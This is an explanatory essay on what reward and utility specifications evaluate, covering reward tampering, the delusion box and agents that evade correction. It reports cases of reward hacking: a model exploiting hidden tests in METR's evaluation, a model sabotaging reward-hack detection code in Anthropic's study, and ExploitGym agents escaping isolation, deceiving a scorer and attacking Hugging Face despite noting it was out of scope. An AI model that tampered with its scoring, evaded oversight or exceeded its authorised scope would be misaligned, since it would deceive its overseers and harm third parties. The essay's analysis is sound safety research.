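# What a Reward or Value Specification for an AI System Must Fix About the Quantity It Evaluates

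## What a reward or value specification has to settle

Designers of AI systems often use a number to specify what a system should achieve. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from the consequences of its own actions, a reward function scores each step of the system's behaviour, and training favours behaviour with a high expected total score. Decision theorists use a utility function, which scores outcomes. Developers of language models often use a reward model, which is a reward function fitted to data, usually people's comparisons of behaviour. The input to each of these functions is the evaluated quantity. It can be a signal that arrives at a sensor, a state of the world, a whole course of events, a single action or a person's judgement. The choice of input can change the number a great deal, even when everybody agrees on what the system did.

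In a June 2026 evaluation, the nonprofit METR (2026), which tests advanced AI models, ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a suite of software tasks to estimate its 50% time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), a paper by METR researchers, introduced this measure. It is the task length at which a curve fitted to the model's successes and failures predicts a 50% chance of success. Task length is the time a human expert needs to complete the task. METR detected cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol at a higher rate than in any public model it had run with the same agent software. It defined cheating as improving the score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallowed. In one task, the model included exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about a hidden test suite. In another, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected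 answer.

METR's standard method counts cheating attempts as failures, which gave an estimate of about 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40 hours). Discarding the attempts gave 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400 hours), and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours.

METR does not regard any of these figures as a robust measurement of the model's capabilities. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data at all on several informative long tasks, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page that tracks the measure, carries a warning that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. So it would be a mistake to read the gap between 11.3 and 270 hours as the size of anything in particular. It is still large beside the ordinary uncertainty, which METR (2026) had put in January at about a factor of two in each direction, and more for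 the newest models. METR's own view that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond the state of the art came from other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, and from the long-term trend. (OpenAI had to approve the post before publication; METR states that it changed no conclusions as a result.)

All three estimates come from the same runs, but they differ in whether success means a result that the scoring program accepts or a solution within the rules of the task. METR was measuring a model, not training it, but a developer who trains a model on such a score has to make the same choice, and training then strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. Researchers call it reward hacking when a system scores well in a way the designer did not want.

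### States, actions, rewards and returns

Suppose a user asks a coding agent, a language model with access to files and a command line, to repair a program that fails its tests. At any moment the world is in some state *s*, which includes the contents of the files, the set-up of the machine and any unnoticed faults in the program. The agent takes an action *a*, such as editing a line or running the tests, and the world moves to a new state *s′* with probability P(*s′* | *s*, *a*). The agent seldom has access to the full state. It receives an observation, such as a printed list of passing and failing tests. The full sequence of states or observations and actions over an episode is called a history or, in many papers, a trajectory. A policy π is the rule the agent uses to choose actions based on what it has observed.

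In its most common form a reward function gives a number r(*s*, *a*, *s′*) to each step. The return G adds these numbers up along a history, usually with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards:

G = r(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γ r(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ² r(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

The value function gives the return that one can expect from a state onward if the agent follows policy π:

V^π(s) = E_π[G | s₀ = s]

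Reward and value are easy to confuse because people call a state "good" when it has either a high reward or a high value. The lecture notes *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) use chess to separate them. A player who cares only about the result gives a reward of 1 to won positions, −1 to lost positions and 0 to everything else. Before the game ends, a position in which the player still has a queen has a reward of 0, but it may have a high value because the queen helps the player win.

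Rewarding a state because it leads to something good can do a lot of damage, even if the reward is relatively small. Van Roy describes a world with three states: a common state with reward 0, where the system tends to spend long periods, a waypoint with reward −1, and a goal with a large reward M, which the system can reach only through the waypoint. Suppose the designer instead gives the waypoint a reward of M/20 because it leads to the goal. If M is large and the way out of the common state is slow enough, the policy with the highest average score now goes to the waypoint and stays there. Under the true reward, it receives −1 at every step there, which is the worst possible average in that world. Rewarding a coding agent for each run of the tests would be a similar mistake, because running tests helps the agent make a repair but has no value to the user in itself.

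Authors also differ on what r takes as its input, which affects what a designer can reward. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (Lu, Van Roy and colleagues, 2021) leaves the state of the world out of the reward function and uses only the history of actions and observations so far, the latest action and the next observation. With r(*s*, *a*, *s′*), a designer can specify a reward for a correct program even if nobody can tell whether the program is correct. With the function of Lu and colleagues, two repairs that produce the same actions and the same screen output must receive the same reward, even if one contains a hidden fault.

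Lu and colleagues also depart from the standard textbook, by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, on what reward is. The textbook treats reward as a signal that the environment supplies. Lu and colleagues treat it as a function that the designer chooses and that expresses preferences. They add that this function may just return a reward signal if the observation contains one. The signal is then one of the quantities that the designer could choose to evaluate.

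### What the utility theorem leaves open

Much of the case for describing goals with numbers goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern. They considered an agent that ranks lotteries, which are options that lead to various outcomes with known probabilities. Their axioms require that the ranking compare every pair of lotteries, contain no cycles, have no sudden jumps as probabilities change slightly, and keep two lotteries in the same order when the same third lottery is mixed into both. They proved that, given these axioms, some function u on the outcomes represents the ranking, meaning that the agent ranks lottery L at least as high as lottery M exactly when the expected value of u is at least as high under L as under M.

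The proof works for any set of outcomes. In the coding case, the outcomes could be final states of the program, complete histories of the repair, or messages on the user's screen. Using only final states is a stronger assumption than using complete histories, because the agent must then be indifferent between any two repairs that leave the program in the same state.

How much the theorem rules out depends on what counts as an outcome. An agent might spend an hour repeatedly renaming a variable and then renaming it back. If outcomes are states of the program together with the user's bill, the hour leaves the program unchanged and raises the bill, so any utility function that prefers a lower bill ranks it below doing nothing. If outcomes are histories, a utility function that assigns 1 to this exact history and 0 to every other makes the behaviour optimal. Arguments that a rational AI system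 must behave in a particular way therefore need a premise about what the outcomes are, which the theorem does not supply.

Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, point out that von Neumann and Morgenstern's utilities are unique only up to a positive affine transformation, so for any positive number c and any number k, cu + k represents the same preferences as u. Suppose u gives 10 to a repaired program, 0 to an unchanged one and −90 to the loss of the user's data. An agent that can attempt a risky repair, which either succeeds or destroys the data, should attempt it only if the chance of success is above 90%. Doubling the three numbers and adding 5 gives 25, 5 and −175, and the threshold is still 90%. Replacing −90 with −10 in the original numbers keeps the order of the outcomes but lowers the threshold to 50%. The choice of zero point and unit therefore doesn't affect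 what the agent should do, but the relative sizes of the gaps between utilities determine how much risk it accepts.

### Five things to settle

A designer who writes a reward or utility function, or collects data to learn one, has to settle what object the function evaluates, which concepts it uses to describe that object, what period it covers and how it adds up value over that period, whose evaluation counts and when, and which numerical differences are meaningful. If the designer doesn't specify one of these, the software will use a default.

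The object comes first, because the rest depends on it. For the coding agent there are at least five candidates.

| Evaluated quantity | What the evaluator would have to know | Where trouble can arise |
|---|---|---|
| Reported test results | The output of the test run | The agent can weaken the tests or write code that recognises them |
| The program's correctness | The program's behaviour on every relevant input | Nobody can check every input, and the agent may reach a correct program by unacceptable means |
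| The whole history of the repair | Every action and its effects | A long record is expensive to judge |
| A reviewer's approval of each edit | The reviewer's judgement when the agent proposes the edit | The reviewer can miss a fault or reject a sound edit that looks odd |
| What the user wants | The user's aims, which the request states only in part | The user may be undecided or may change their mind |

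All five may agree when a careful agent makes an easy repair, but there is some evidence that they differ in practice. METR reports that the performance of AI agents falls substantially when it scores their work holistically rather than by an algorithm, and it describes its tasks as much cleaner than most paid work. The finding supports a distinction between passing tests and doing a satisfactory job. It does not show that a reviewer's verdict is the better target for training, since reviewers also make mistakes.

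An ontology is the set of concepts in which a person, a model or a specification describes the world. "Correct" is a word from the user's ontology. For a shop owner it may mean that customers can pay, which the files on disk don't record. Van Roy formalizes the problem. The agent builds its state from what it observes, using an update rule S_{t+1} = g(S_t, A_t, O_{t+1}), where A is the action and O the observation. A person who judges the agent may track events with a different update rule, and so have different states in mind, and may attach rewards to those states. Learning the person's reward function then requires working out both what the states are and how the person values them.

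A specification must settle when rewards stop counting and how to combine rewards from different times. If the episode ends when the agent submits its repair, a crash the next day has no effect on the return. Lu and colleagues sum rewards without a discount up to a chosen horizon, while Abel and Ho describe the discounted sum as the typical choice. With γ = 0.99, a loss 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its size, and a loss 500 steps away for less than 1%. Any plain sum also allows many small gains to outweigh one large harm. For example, a hundred tidy edits at 1 point each and a deleted database at −50 still total +50. A designer who finds that unacceptable needs different numbers or a different way of combining them.

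Whose evaluation counts depends partly on who has authority and partly on when they judge. The author of the tests, the reviewer, the user who made the request and the company that trained the agent may all judge the same repair differently, and the user may judge it differently after a month of use. Even a score that looks automatic can depend on several people's judgement. For its time horizons, METR flags suspicious runs by keyword search, with language models and by hand, and several human reviewers then decide whether to change the score. METR has since come to rely more on human judgement. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published in November, presents a new round of METR's measurements. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays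 a report by MIT Technology Review, the new round includes much longer and more open-ended tasks. In one of them, models designed new evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs and judged none of them useful. Such a score depends on who the researchers are and what they need, in a way that a passing test does not.

Abel and Ho argue that a reward of 7 means nothing apart from the preferences it stands for. They add that a set of preferences does not determine a reward function until someone has also chosen how rewards combine over time. That choice also affects whether rewards can be shifted by a constant without changing the preferences they represent. Van Roy notes that such a shift leaves preferences between policies unchanged, which is true in his setting, where the agent runs forever and the measure is average reward per step. The shift can change preferences when the agent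 controls how long the episode lasts. If the coding agent receives −1 per step until it finishes, a 10-step repair (return −10) beats a 50-step repair (return −50). Adding 2 to every step's reward makes the slower repair better, with a return of 50 against 10.

### Which quantity, and whether to fix it or learn it

Researchers disagree about which quantity an AI system's reward or utility should evaluate. A received signal is the easiest to supply, since the system needs no concept of a program or a user to register it. Critics object that a capable system may change the signal without improving what the signal is meant to measure, which researchers call reward tampering. Evaluating the state of the world instead would remove the incentive to tamper, provided that the system's model of the world contains the right things. Others want to evaluate whole histories, partly because, as Abel and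 Ho recount, there are sets of acceptable policies that no reward on individual steps can single out. Still others would have an overseer judge actions or reasoning steps before their consequences occur, and accept that the system may then pass over good plans that the overseer does not understand.

Another disagreement is whether a designer must fix the quantity in advance or can let the system learn it. Van Roy observes that in chess, one can write down exactly what the player cares about. He considers this difficult and perhaps impossible in more complex domains, where there may be infinitely many states to score. For these he turns to methods that infer a reward function from people's choices, though he reports that systems trained this way remain prone to reward hacking.

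The two disagreements overlap because a learning system needs data about something in particular. Its designers have to decide whether to show people finished programs, single edits or full records of the work, and how to interpret the answers. Suppose a user compares pairs of finished repairs, and in every pair the program that passes its tests is also the one that works. The user will make the same choices whether they care about passing tests or having a working program, so a system that learns from those choices needs some other basis for favoring one interpretation.

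## Evaluating the signal received or the world behind it

A received signal, such as a test result, is easy to supply, and Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis offers a general defence of using one. The hypothesis, as quoted in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023), is that all goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a "received scalar signal", a single number that reaches the agent from outside. The paper treats this as true only of goals that meet certain conditions.

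*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) proposes that perception, planning, language and most other abilities arise because an agent needs them to maximise reward in a rich environment. The paper warns readers not to confuse this with Sutton's hypothesis, which is about which goals a reward can express. Its main example is AlphaZero, a program that learned Go with a reward of 0 until the end of the game and then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. AlphaZero had none of the separate objectives that earlier researchers had written for openings, tactics and endgames, but it still found new opening sequences and learned to play safe when ahead.

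A signal can also carry a person's judgement. Silver and colleagues count thumbs-up buttons, questionnaires and spoken comments as possible sources of reward, which lets a designer pursue a goal they can recognise but not define. Signals also have a practical advantage for developers of language models, who train them on mathematics problems with known answers and on programming tasks with tests. A checker returns 1 or 0 for each attempt, and it can score a huge number of attempts using few resources and without any theory of what the world contains.

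These are good reasons to expect training on a signal to produce capable agents, but weaker reasons to expect those agents to do what the designer wants. Silver and colleagues expect many different reward signals to produce similar abilities, so on their account an agent with a badly chosen signal could be just as capable as an agent with a good one. They also place the reward signal in the environment, which they define as everything outside the decision-making part of the agent, including its body and sensors. The agent's actions affect the environment, and nothing in this set-up prevents the agent from acting on the source of its reward.

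### The delusion box

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) studied agents that can change their own inputs in any way they choose, an ability the paper calls the delusion box. Ring and Orseau started from AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power that considers every computable environment. They compared agents that seek reward, accurate predictions, knowledge, or a goal defined over their observations, and concluded that only the knowledge-seeking agent behaves as expected. It learns nothing new about the environment from inputs it has written for itself, so the box is useless to it. LessWrong's encyclopedia entry *Delusion box* explains that the reward-seeking agent's utility depends only on its inputs, so it would replace them with whatever input indicates maximum reward, regardless of the effect on anything else.

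Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, use the philosopher Robert Nozick's experience machine, which offers a person pleasant delusions but makes them useless to the real world, to contrast two kinds of agent. An agent that maximises reward would enter the machine, while one whose utility depends on the state of the world would stay out.

The coding agent faces a simple version of the choice. Suppose that an honest repair works with probability 0.8 and that the tests report its success or failure correctly. Altering the tests always produces a report of success and leaves the program broken. If the reward is 1 for a report of success and 0 otherwise, the expected rewards are:

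- honest repair: 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8
- altering the tests: 1

A policy that maximises the received signal alters the tests. Better repair skills don't help, because even a 99% success rate is below 1.

If a reviewer catches altered tests with probability q and sets the reward to 0, altering them earns 1 − q on average, so honest repair, which earns 0.8 on average, is better when q is above 0.2. Harder tasks require a higher q. If the agent can repair the program only 10% of the time, the reviewer has to catch more than 90% of alterations. If the task is impossible, any chance of escaping detection makes tampering the better policy. The incentive to tamper is therefore strongest on the tasks where an honest agent would most often have to report failure.

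### Computing utility from a model of the world

Two early proposals tried to get rid of the reward signal. Daniel Dewey's (2011) replaced it with a utility function over the agent's whole history of actions and observations. The utility still depends on what the agent has observed, but the history also includes any actions that may have interfered with those observations. Dewey also suggested that the agent could be uncertain about the right utility function and learn about it from experience, which he called value learning.

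Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, has the agent infer a model of its environment from its interactions and then compute utility from that model. Observations keep the model accurate, but the agent gets no utility from the observations themselves. Everitt and Hutter find this a convincing defence against the delusion box, since the quantity the agent maximises does not include the reward signal.

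In the coding example, let utility be 1 if the agent's model contains a working program and 0 otherwise. Honest repair has an expected utility of 0.8. Altering the tests has an expected utility of 0, because an agent with an accurate model predicts a broken program and a false report. The agent's preference therefore switches to honest repair, without the need for a reviewer.

But under this specification, the agent could attempt the repair and alter the tests only if the repair fails. The program would then work with probability 0.8, the same as when the agent reports its failures, so covering up a failure and reporting it have the same expected utility. A designer who wants an honest report has to include the condition of the tests, or the user's knowledge, in the part of the world that the utility function evaluates.

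The result also depends on how the model treats evidence. Suppose the model has learned from ordinary programming work that passing tests indicate a working program, and it ignores who changed the tests. If it assigns a probability of 0.9 to the program working after the altered tests pass, the agent will alter them, because 0.9 is more than 0.8. Replacing the signal with a model therefore helps only if the model represents the program separately from reports about it.

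Hibbard accepts that his approach needs an accurate model. In a later note, *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, he replies that agents with inaccurate models will have much simpler failures anyway, just as someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot themselves while trying to dry their hair. This is true but doesn't fully answer the worry. An agent needs an accurate model to act well under any specification, but Hibbard's designer must also locate the working program inside a model that the agent has learned for itself. Hibbard proposes to express the utility function as a set of specifications to match against the model. He concedes that these are prior assumptions about the environment and that the approach will not work in arbitrary environments. Everitt and Hutter add that such a function may be very hard to write if the agent represents the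 world in an opaque form, as a neural network does.

### Tampering with the reward function

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) separates two problems that the delusion box combines. An agent can change the rule that computes its reward, or it can change only the information that the rule receives. The coding agent does the first if it rewrites the tests, and the second if it leaves the tests untouched but makes them run on a dummy program that passes.

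Their method uses causal influence diagrams, which show the agent's decisions as squares, its rewards as diamonds and everything else as circles, with arrows for causal influence. In their terms, an agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event increases the reward it observes. However capable the agent is, influencing a variable can be an instrumental goal only if a chain of arrows leads from a decision, through that variable, to a reward. Such a chain does not guarantee that the agent has the goal, because it shows only that an effect is possible.

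In one example, an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area on a small grid. The user wants only diamonds, but the implemented reward function initially rewards rocks too. If the agent passes the user, the user corrects the reward function. The agent can also change the function itself by stepping on tiles that switch the reward for each kind of object between −1 and +1. At time *t* the observed reward is R(S_t; Θ_t), where S_t is the state of the grid and Θ_t contains the current rewards for rocks and diamonds. The agent's action can affect the next Θ, which in turn affects the next reward. A standard optimal agent uses this influence to set both rewards to +1 and collects all the rocks and diamonds.

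Jürgen Schmidhuber (2007), who was designing agents that could rewrite any part of their own code, supplied the remedy, which is that the agent should judge each plan by the reward function it has when it makes the plan. At time *k*, the agent then maximizes the sum of R(S_t; Θ_k) over future steps instead of the sum of R(S_t; Θ_t). Its next action cannot affect Θ_k, which is already set, and later versions of Θ no longer appear in the sum. The coding agent would predict the program that each plan leaves behind and run the current tests on the predicted program. Altering the tests would leave the program broken, so that plan fails the current tests and scores 0, while repairing the program scores 0.8.

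This prevents a change to the reward function from directly raising the reward, but the change can still affect the reward indirectly. If the reward function changes tomorrow, the agent will act differently tomorrow, and its actions will produce states that today's function may rate badly. An agent that takes this into account has a reason to protect its present reward function. On the grid, it no longer tampers in the obvious sense, but it evades correction by avoiding the user and stepping around the tiles while it goes on collecting rocks.

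Everitt and colleagues describe a second kind of planner that ignores this effect, an idea they take from Orseau and Armstrong's (2016) work on agents that people can safely interrupt. It chooses each action as if it would use today's reward function for all its later actions. This leaves the longer route out of its calculation, so it has no reason to cause or prevent a change to its reward function. On the grid, it doesn't go out of its way to avoid the user, so the user corrects it and it collects diamonds as intended. But the planner's assumption may be false. It can waste effort by moving rocks into the goal area and removing them later, and it won't protect its reward function from accidents.

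These results assume that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. This assumption fails if other parties can read the function and use it to decide whether to cooperate, because the agent may then change it to make a good impression. The results also assume that rewards depend on states and not on which reward function is in force. For the planner that protects its reward function, the function must also carry no information about how the world will develop. Otherwise the agent might modify it just to learn from the user's reaction.

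Everitt and colleagues also analyse agents that try to learn the intended reward function. If the agent treats the user's corrections purely as evidence about a fixed but unknown function, its only reason to influence the corrections is to make them more informative. Designers usually want this, but Everitt and colleagues note that such an agent might still forcefully interrogate its user, and might ignore a valid correction if its assumptions about how users give corrections are wrong.

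### Tampering with the inputs

Judging plans by the current reward function does not stop an agent from giving that function false input. The current tests would pass the dummy program, so a plan to substitute it still scores 1. Everitt and colleagues model this problem on the same grid by letting the agent attach fake pictures of diamonds to its own field of view. The reward function counts diamonds in the latest view of the goal area, so the best policy is to cover the view with fake diamonds and go to the goal area. Their diagram shows this influence as a path of arrows from the action to the relation between the world and the observation, then to the observation and the reward.

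If an agent plans from the same observations that the reward function uses to compute reward, it has a reason not to fake them, because faking them deprives it of information it may need. A coding agent usually has no such reason, because it can keep an accurate view of the files while the scoring program receives a false one.

Everitt and colleagues examine two solutions. The first is a reward function over the agent's whole history, which can withhold reward as soon as the agent departs from a policy known to work, but a designer who knew the full policy could simply program it. The second develops Hibbard's idea by applying the reward function to the agent's belief state, its internal summary of what it has seen and done. An agent that has faked its camera view still believes that the diamonds are where it left them, so the fake view earns no reward.

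This solution requires the relation between the agent's beliefs and the world to stay stable. One version of a predictive model might represent 90% confidence in state 1 over state 2 as (0.9, 0.1), and a later version might represent the same confidence as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function computed from these numbers would then encourage the opposite behaviour even though nothing in the world had changed. Everitt and colleagues address this as before, by having the agent plan as if its current model will remain in use. The reward function must also interpret the beliefs correctly, or the agent can score well by entering belief states that the function misinterprets.

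Finally, the agent's observations must sometimes reveal whether the task is complete. A belief state summarises the history, so it can't contain more information than the history does. If no test, user report or later crash ever distinguishes a sound repair from a faulty one, the agent's beliefs can't either. Everitt and colleagues suggest giving reward only when the history makes success clear. In the coding case, this would give the agent a reason to run honest tests, but it would also deny credit for good repairs that the agent can't demonstrate.

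The table adds these cases to the coding example, and also a program that returns the expected answers for the test cases but fails on all other inputs. The table assumes that the agent predicts the results correctly and, in the last row, that the reward function also reads the agent's beliefs correctly.

| Quantity evaluated | Honest repair | Alter the tests | Run the tests on a dummy program | Write code that fits only the tests |
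|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test report received | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Today's tests, on whatever program they will receive | 0.8 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Agent's belief that the user's program works | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The code that fits only the tests exploits a poor choice of tests. It involves no tampering, since the tests and their inputs are intact. Everitt and colleagues say that their principles leave open the problem of specifying a good reward function. Even the last row avoids this problem only by assuming that someone has already defined "works" in terms of the agent's beliefs.

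### Learning about the world from a signal

A designer who uses a signal does not have to write that definition. Everitt and Hutter try to keep this advantage with value reinforcement learning, in which the agent treats reward as evidence about an unknown utility function over states of the world. Treating reward as evidence is not enough by itself, as the coding example shows.

Suppose the agent assigns a probability of 0.95 to the hypothesis that the user wants a working program and 0.05 to the hypothesis that the user wants passing tests, whether or not the program works. If the agent alters the tests, it will receive a reward of 1. A user who wanted a working program would have given that state a reward of 0, so the agent will conclude that the user wanted passing tests and that altering them was a complete success. Because the agent foresees this, it values altering the tests at 1 and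 the honest repair at 0.8. Everitt and Hutter prove more generally that, without a further constraint, their agent assigns every action the same value as an ordinary reward maximiser would.

The constraint compares two predictions. B(r | s) is the probability that the agent will actually receive reward r in state s. C(r | s) is the probability, given its current beliefs about the utility function, that state s deserves reward r. The agent may take an action only if, for every state s that might result and every reward r,

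B(r | s) = C(r | s)

After altering the tests, the agent is certain to receive a reward of 1, but it gives a probability of only 0.05 that the state deserves one. The two predictions disagree, so the action is not allowed. They agree for the honest repair, since both hypotheses give 1 to a working program that passes and 0 to a broken program that fails. Everitt and Hutter then show that the value of any permitted action reduces to

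V(a) = Σ B(s | a) C(u) u(s), summed over states s and utility functions u

The received reward is no longer part of the quantity the agent maximizes. The agent can still learn from the rewards it gets, but the beliefs an action will produce can't be its reason for choosing that action. The paper compares this to looking in a fridge, where deciding to look should not make you believe there is milk inside, but seeing the milk should.

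An advantage of this constraint is that the designer does not have to list the actions that count as tampering. But it applies to every state with a probability above zero, so it would forbid even an honest repair with a one-in-a-million chance of corrupting the test report. Everitt and Hutter assume that at least one permitted action always exists, and they prove their result for an agent that acts once. The constraint's effect also depends heavily on the agent's starting beliefs. If the agent were certain that the user wanted passing tests, the two predictions would agree and it would be free to alter the tests. Everitt and Hutter leave open how to specify these beliefs robustly.

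### Do trained systems pursue reward?

This analysis concerns agents that choose actions by their expected reward or utility. Training a neural network with reward may not produce such an agent, and researchers disagree about how likely it is to do so.

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward*, argue that a sufficiently advanced agent would probably interfere with its reward. They imagine a box that displays a number for how well the world is going, and a camera that reads the number and passes it to the agent as reward. The agent's experience is equally consistent with its reward being the number on the box or the number the camera sees. It can test this by holding a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera. If the agent then receives a reward of 1, its best plan is to keep control of the camera and prevent anyone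 from interfering, which they think could end in catastrophe if the agent is powerful enough.

The argument assumes that the agent can form hypotheses about as well as a person, can plan rationally under uncertainty, and does not start with a strong bias toward the number on the box. It also assumes that the experiment would sacrifice little reward. The most important premise here is that the agent is trying to maximise future reward at all.

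Alex Turner argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that the computations strengthened by the usual training methods need not represent reward or aim at it. These methods use reward in a formula to adjust the network after it has acted, which strengthens whatever computations produced the rewarded behaviour. Turner adds that a capable agent that cares about something else might deliberately avoid a reward button, because it could foresee that pressing the button would change what it cares about.

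The effect of a reward depends on what the agent does during training. Suppose that a coding agent alters the tests with probability *p* and otherwise attempts an honest repair, so that its expected reward is 0.8 + 0.2*p*. Suppose also that training adjusts only the log-odds of altering the tests, in the direction that raises expected reward. The slope of expected reward with respect to the log-odds is 0.2*p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.05 at *p* = 0.5, about 0.0002 at *p* = 0.001, and zero at *p* = 0. The higher reward for altering the tests therefore has no effect on an agent that never does so in training, but if the agent alters them occasionally, training will make this more common, slowly at first and then faster.

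Both sides can accept this calculation, but they disagree about what the agent learns. It might learn a narrow habit of editing test files, a general aim of getting high scores, or something else with the same effect on the training tasks. Cohen and colleagues' agent could tamper with a scorer it had never touched before, because it would work out that doing so increases its reward. On Turner's account, there is no particular reason to expect that unless training has shaped the agent in that direction. Everitt and colleagues say they focus on the objective used in training, not the goals of the resulting model. Their diagrams therefore show which behaviours a specification would reward, but whether a trained network seeks out those behaviours is an empirical question.

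### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

*Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, November 2025) describes an experiment at Anthropic. Researchers gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on programming environments from Anthropic's production training that they knew were open to such cheating. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to misbehave in tests where cheating on a programming task was not an option. For example, it cooperated with malicious requests, and it sometimes sabotaged code for detecting reward hacking that the researchers had asked it to work on.

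One would expect this cheating under a signal-based specification, and it supports the practical concern behind Cohen and colleagues' argument. However, their argument assumes that the agent discovers the opportunity for itself, and the researchers had told this model about the cheats. The wider misbehaviour is harder to explain as reward-seeking, because training had not rewarded it.

Another result from the study is more favourable to Turner. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it still learned to cheat, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared. The same programs scored the model's work in both cases. Two models can therefore receive high rewards for the same behaviour and develop very different dispositions, which would be surprising if training simply made reward the model's goal.

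The July 2026 incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, is less controlled but closer to the situation that Cohen and colleagues describe. OpenAI was running large numbers of agents on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark in which an agent must obtain a secret string, called a flag, by exploiting one specified vulnerability. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but around 1,200 found a way to communicate, and about 700 of those then attacked Hugging Face. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined about 1,300 records of the agents' work. Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations.

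The ExploitGym paper estimates that 30 to 40% of the benchmark's target programs can't be exploited in the specified way. An agent given one of these tasks can't succeed honestly, and by the earlier calculation, any chance of escaping detection then favours tampering. Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks. They didn't think this was enough, because they had read the paper and inferred that a scorer would check their records for the intended method. They then spent much of their joint effort learning how the scorer worked and how to deceive it.

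According to Wijk and colleagues, the attack on Hugging Face grew out of this effort. They used AI agents to label the motives that 100 of the attackers had expressed in their reasoning during the hour when the most agents joined. By these labels, 97 of the 100 had some interest in the scorer. For around 60%, the main motive was understanding the scorer or getting its source code, and for roughly 30% it was finding solutions or records of other agents' attempts. Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check the labels carefully, and they warn that the labelling model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also one of the models involved in the incident, often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about. The percentages are therefore rough, but the investigators' wider reading of the records also suggests that the scorer was the main interest.

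This looks a lot like the behaviour Cohen and colleagues predicted. The agents formed hypotheses about how they would be scored, tested them with experiments, and tried to control the information the scorer would receive. They also understood what the user wanted. One wrote that "The user only authorizes target server", and many acknowledged that the attack was out of scope, but this rarely changed what they did. An accurate model of the intended task was evidently not enough to make them pursue it. This is consistent with Hibbard's proposal, in which the model matters because the utility function evaluates its contents.

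Other details do not fit an agent that maximises only its own score. OpenAI's scorer did not read the agents' records, so the agents could have got full marks by submitting the flags they had already produced. A reward maximiser could make that mistake, but the help that agents gave each other is harder to explain. Some risked failing their own task by running experiments on the scorer to give the others information about it. OpenAI's system shut agents down after they submitted their work, so these agents could not benefit from what the others learned. Others volunteered to try to take down their own target programs to find out whether an easier version would load instead, though they would almost certainly fail their task if that didn't work.

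Even here the evidence is mixed. Several of the agents that took such risks believed they had already spoiled their chances, and one reasoned that its "own utility" was "maybe already near zero". Another agent, which had come up with one of the experiments, called off its own attempt when it judged the risk to its task too high. These choices suggest that the agents weighed their own success as well as the group's. One researcher told Wijk and colleagues that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, which would fit Turner's view that reward shapes dispositions that then carry over to new situations. The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, so it doesn't show whether the agents had learned to care about scores in general or had learned habits that led them to the scorer on impossible tasks.

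## Evaluating whole histories

In ExploitGym, the benchmark from the Hugging Face incident, a stolen flag is the same string of characters as one obtained by the intended method, so a scorer that reads only the final answer gives both the same score. Many ordinary instructions also can't be checked from the final result alone. "Ask me before you delete anything" concerns the order of two events, and the disk looks the same after the deletion whether or not the agent asked. A designer who cares about how a result was reached can evaluate the whole history of what happened.

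The return scores a whole history by adding up the rewards from each step. A reward function is Markov if each reward depends only on the current state, the action and perhaps the next state. Some goals depend on how events at different steps relate to each other, and no sum of Markov rewards can express them.

### A goal that no sum can express

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) treats a task as a set of acceptable policies. A reward function expresses the task if every acceptable policy has a higher expected return than every unacceptable one. The paper proves that for some of these tasks, no Markov reward function can do this, and a small example shows why.

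Suppose the coding agent has to edit two files. The first writes dates to a database and the second reads them back. The dates can put the day first (D) or the month first (M), as long as both files use the same format. The agent visits each file once, whatever it does, and the reward function receives only the name of the file and the format the agent chooses there. Write w for the reward in the first file and r for the reward in the second. The four possible policies have these returns:

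- G(DD) = w(D) + γ r(D)
- G(MM) = w(M) + γ r(M)
- G(DM) = w(D) + γ r(M)
- G(MD) = w(M) + γ r(D)

The first two policies produce a working program and the last two don't. But the first two returns contain the same four terms as the last two, so

G(DD) + G(MM) = G(DM) + G(MD)

For both working policies to score higher than both broken ones, the left side would have to be larger than the right, which no choice of rewards or discount factor allows. Abel and colleagues' own example requires a different action in each of two states, but the same proof applies if we swap the action names in one state.

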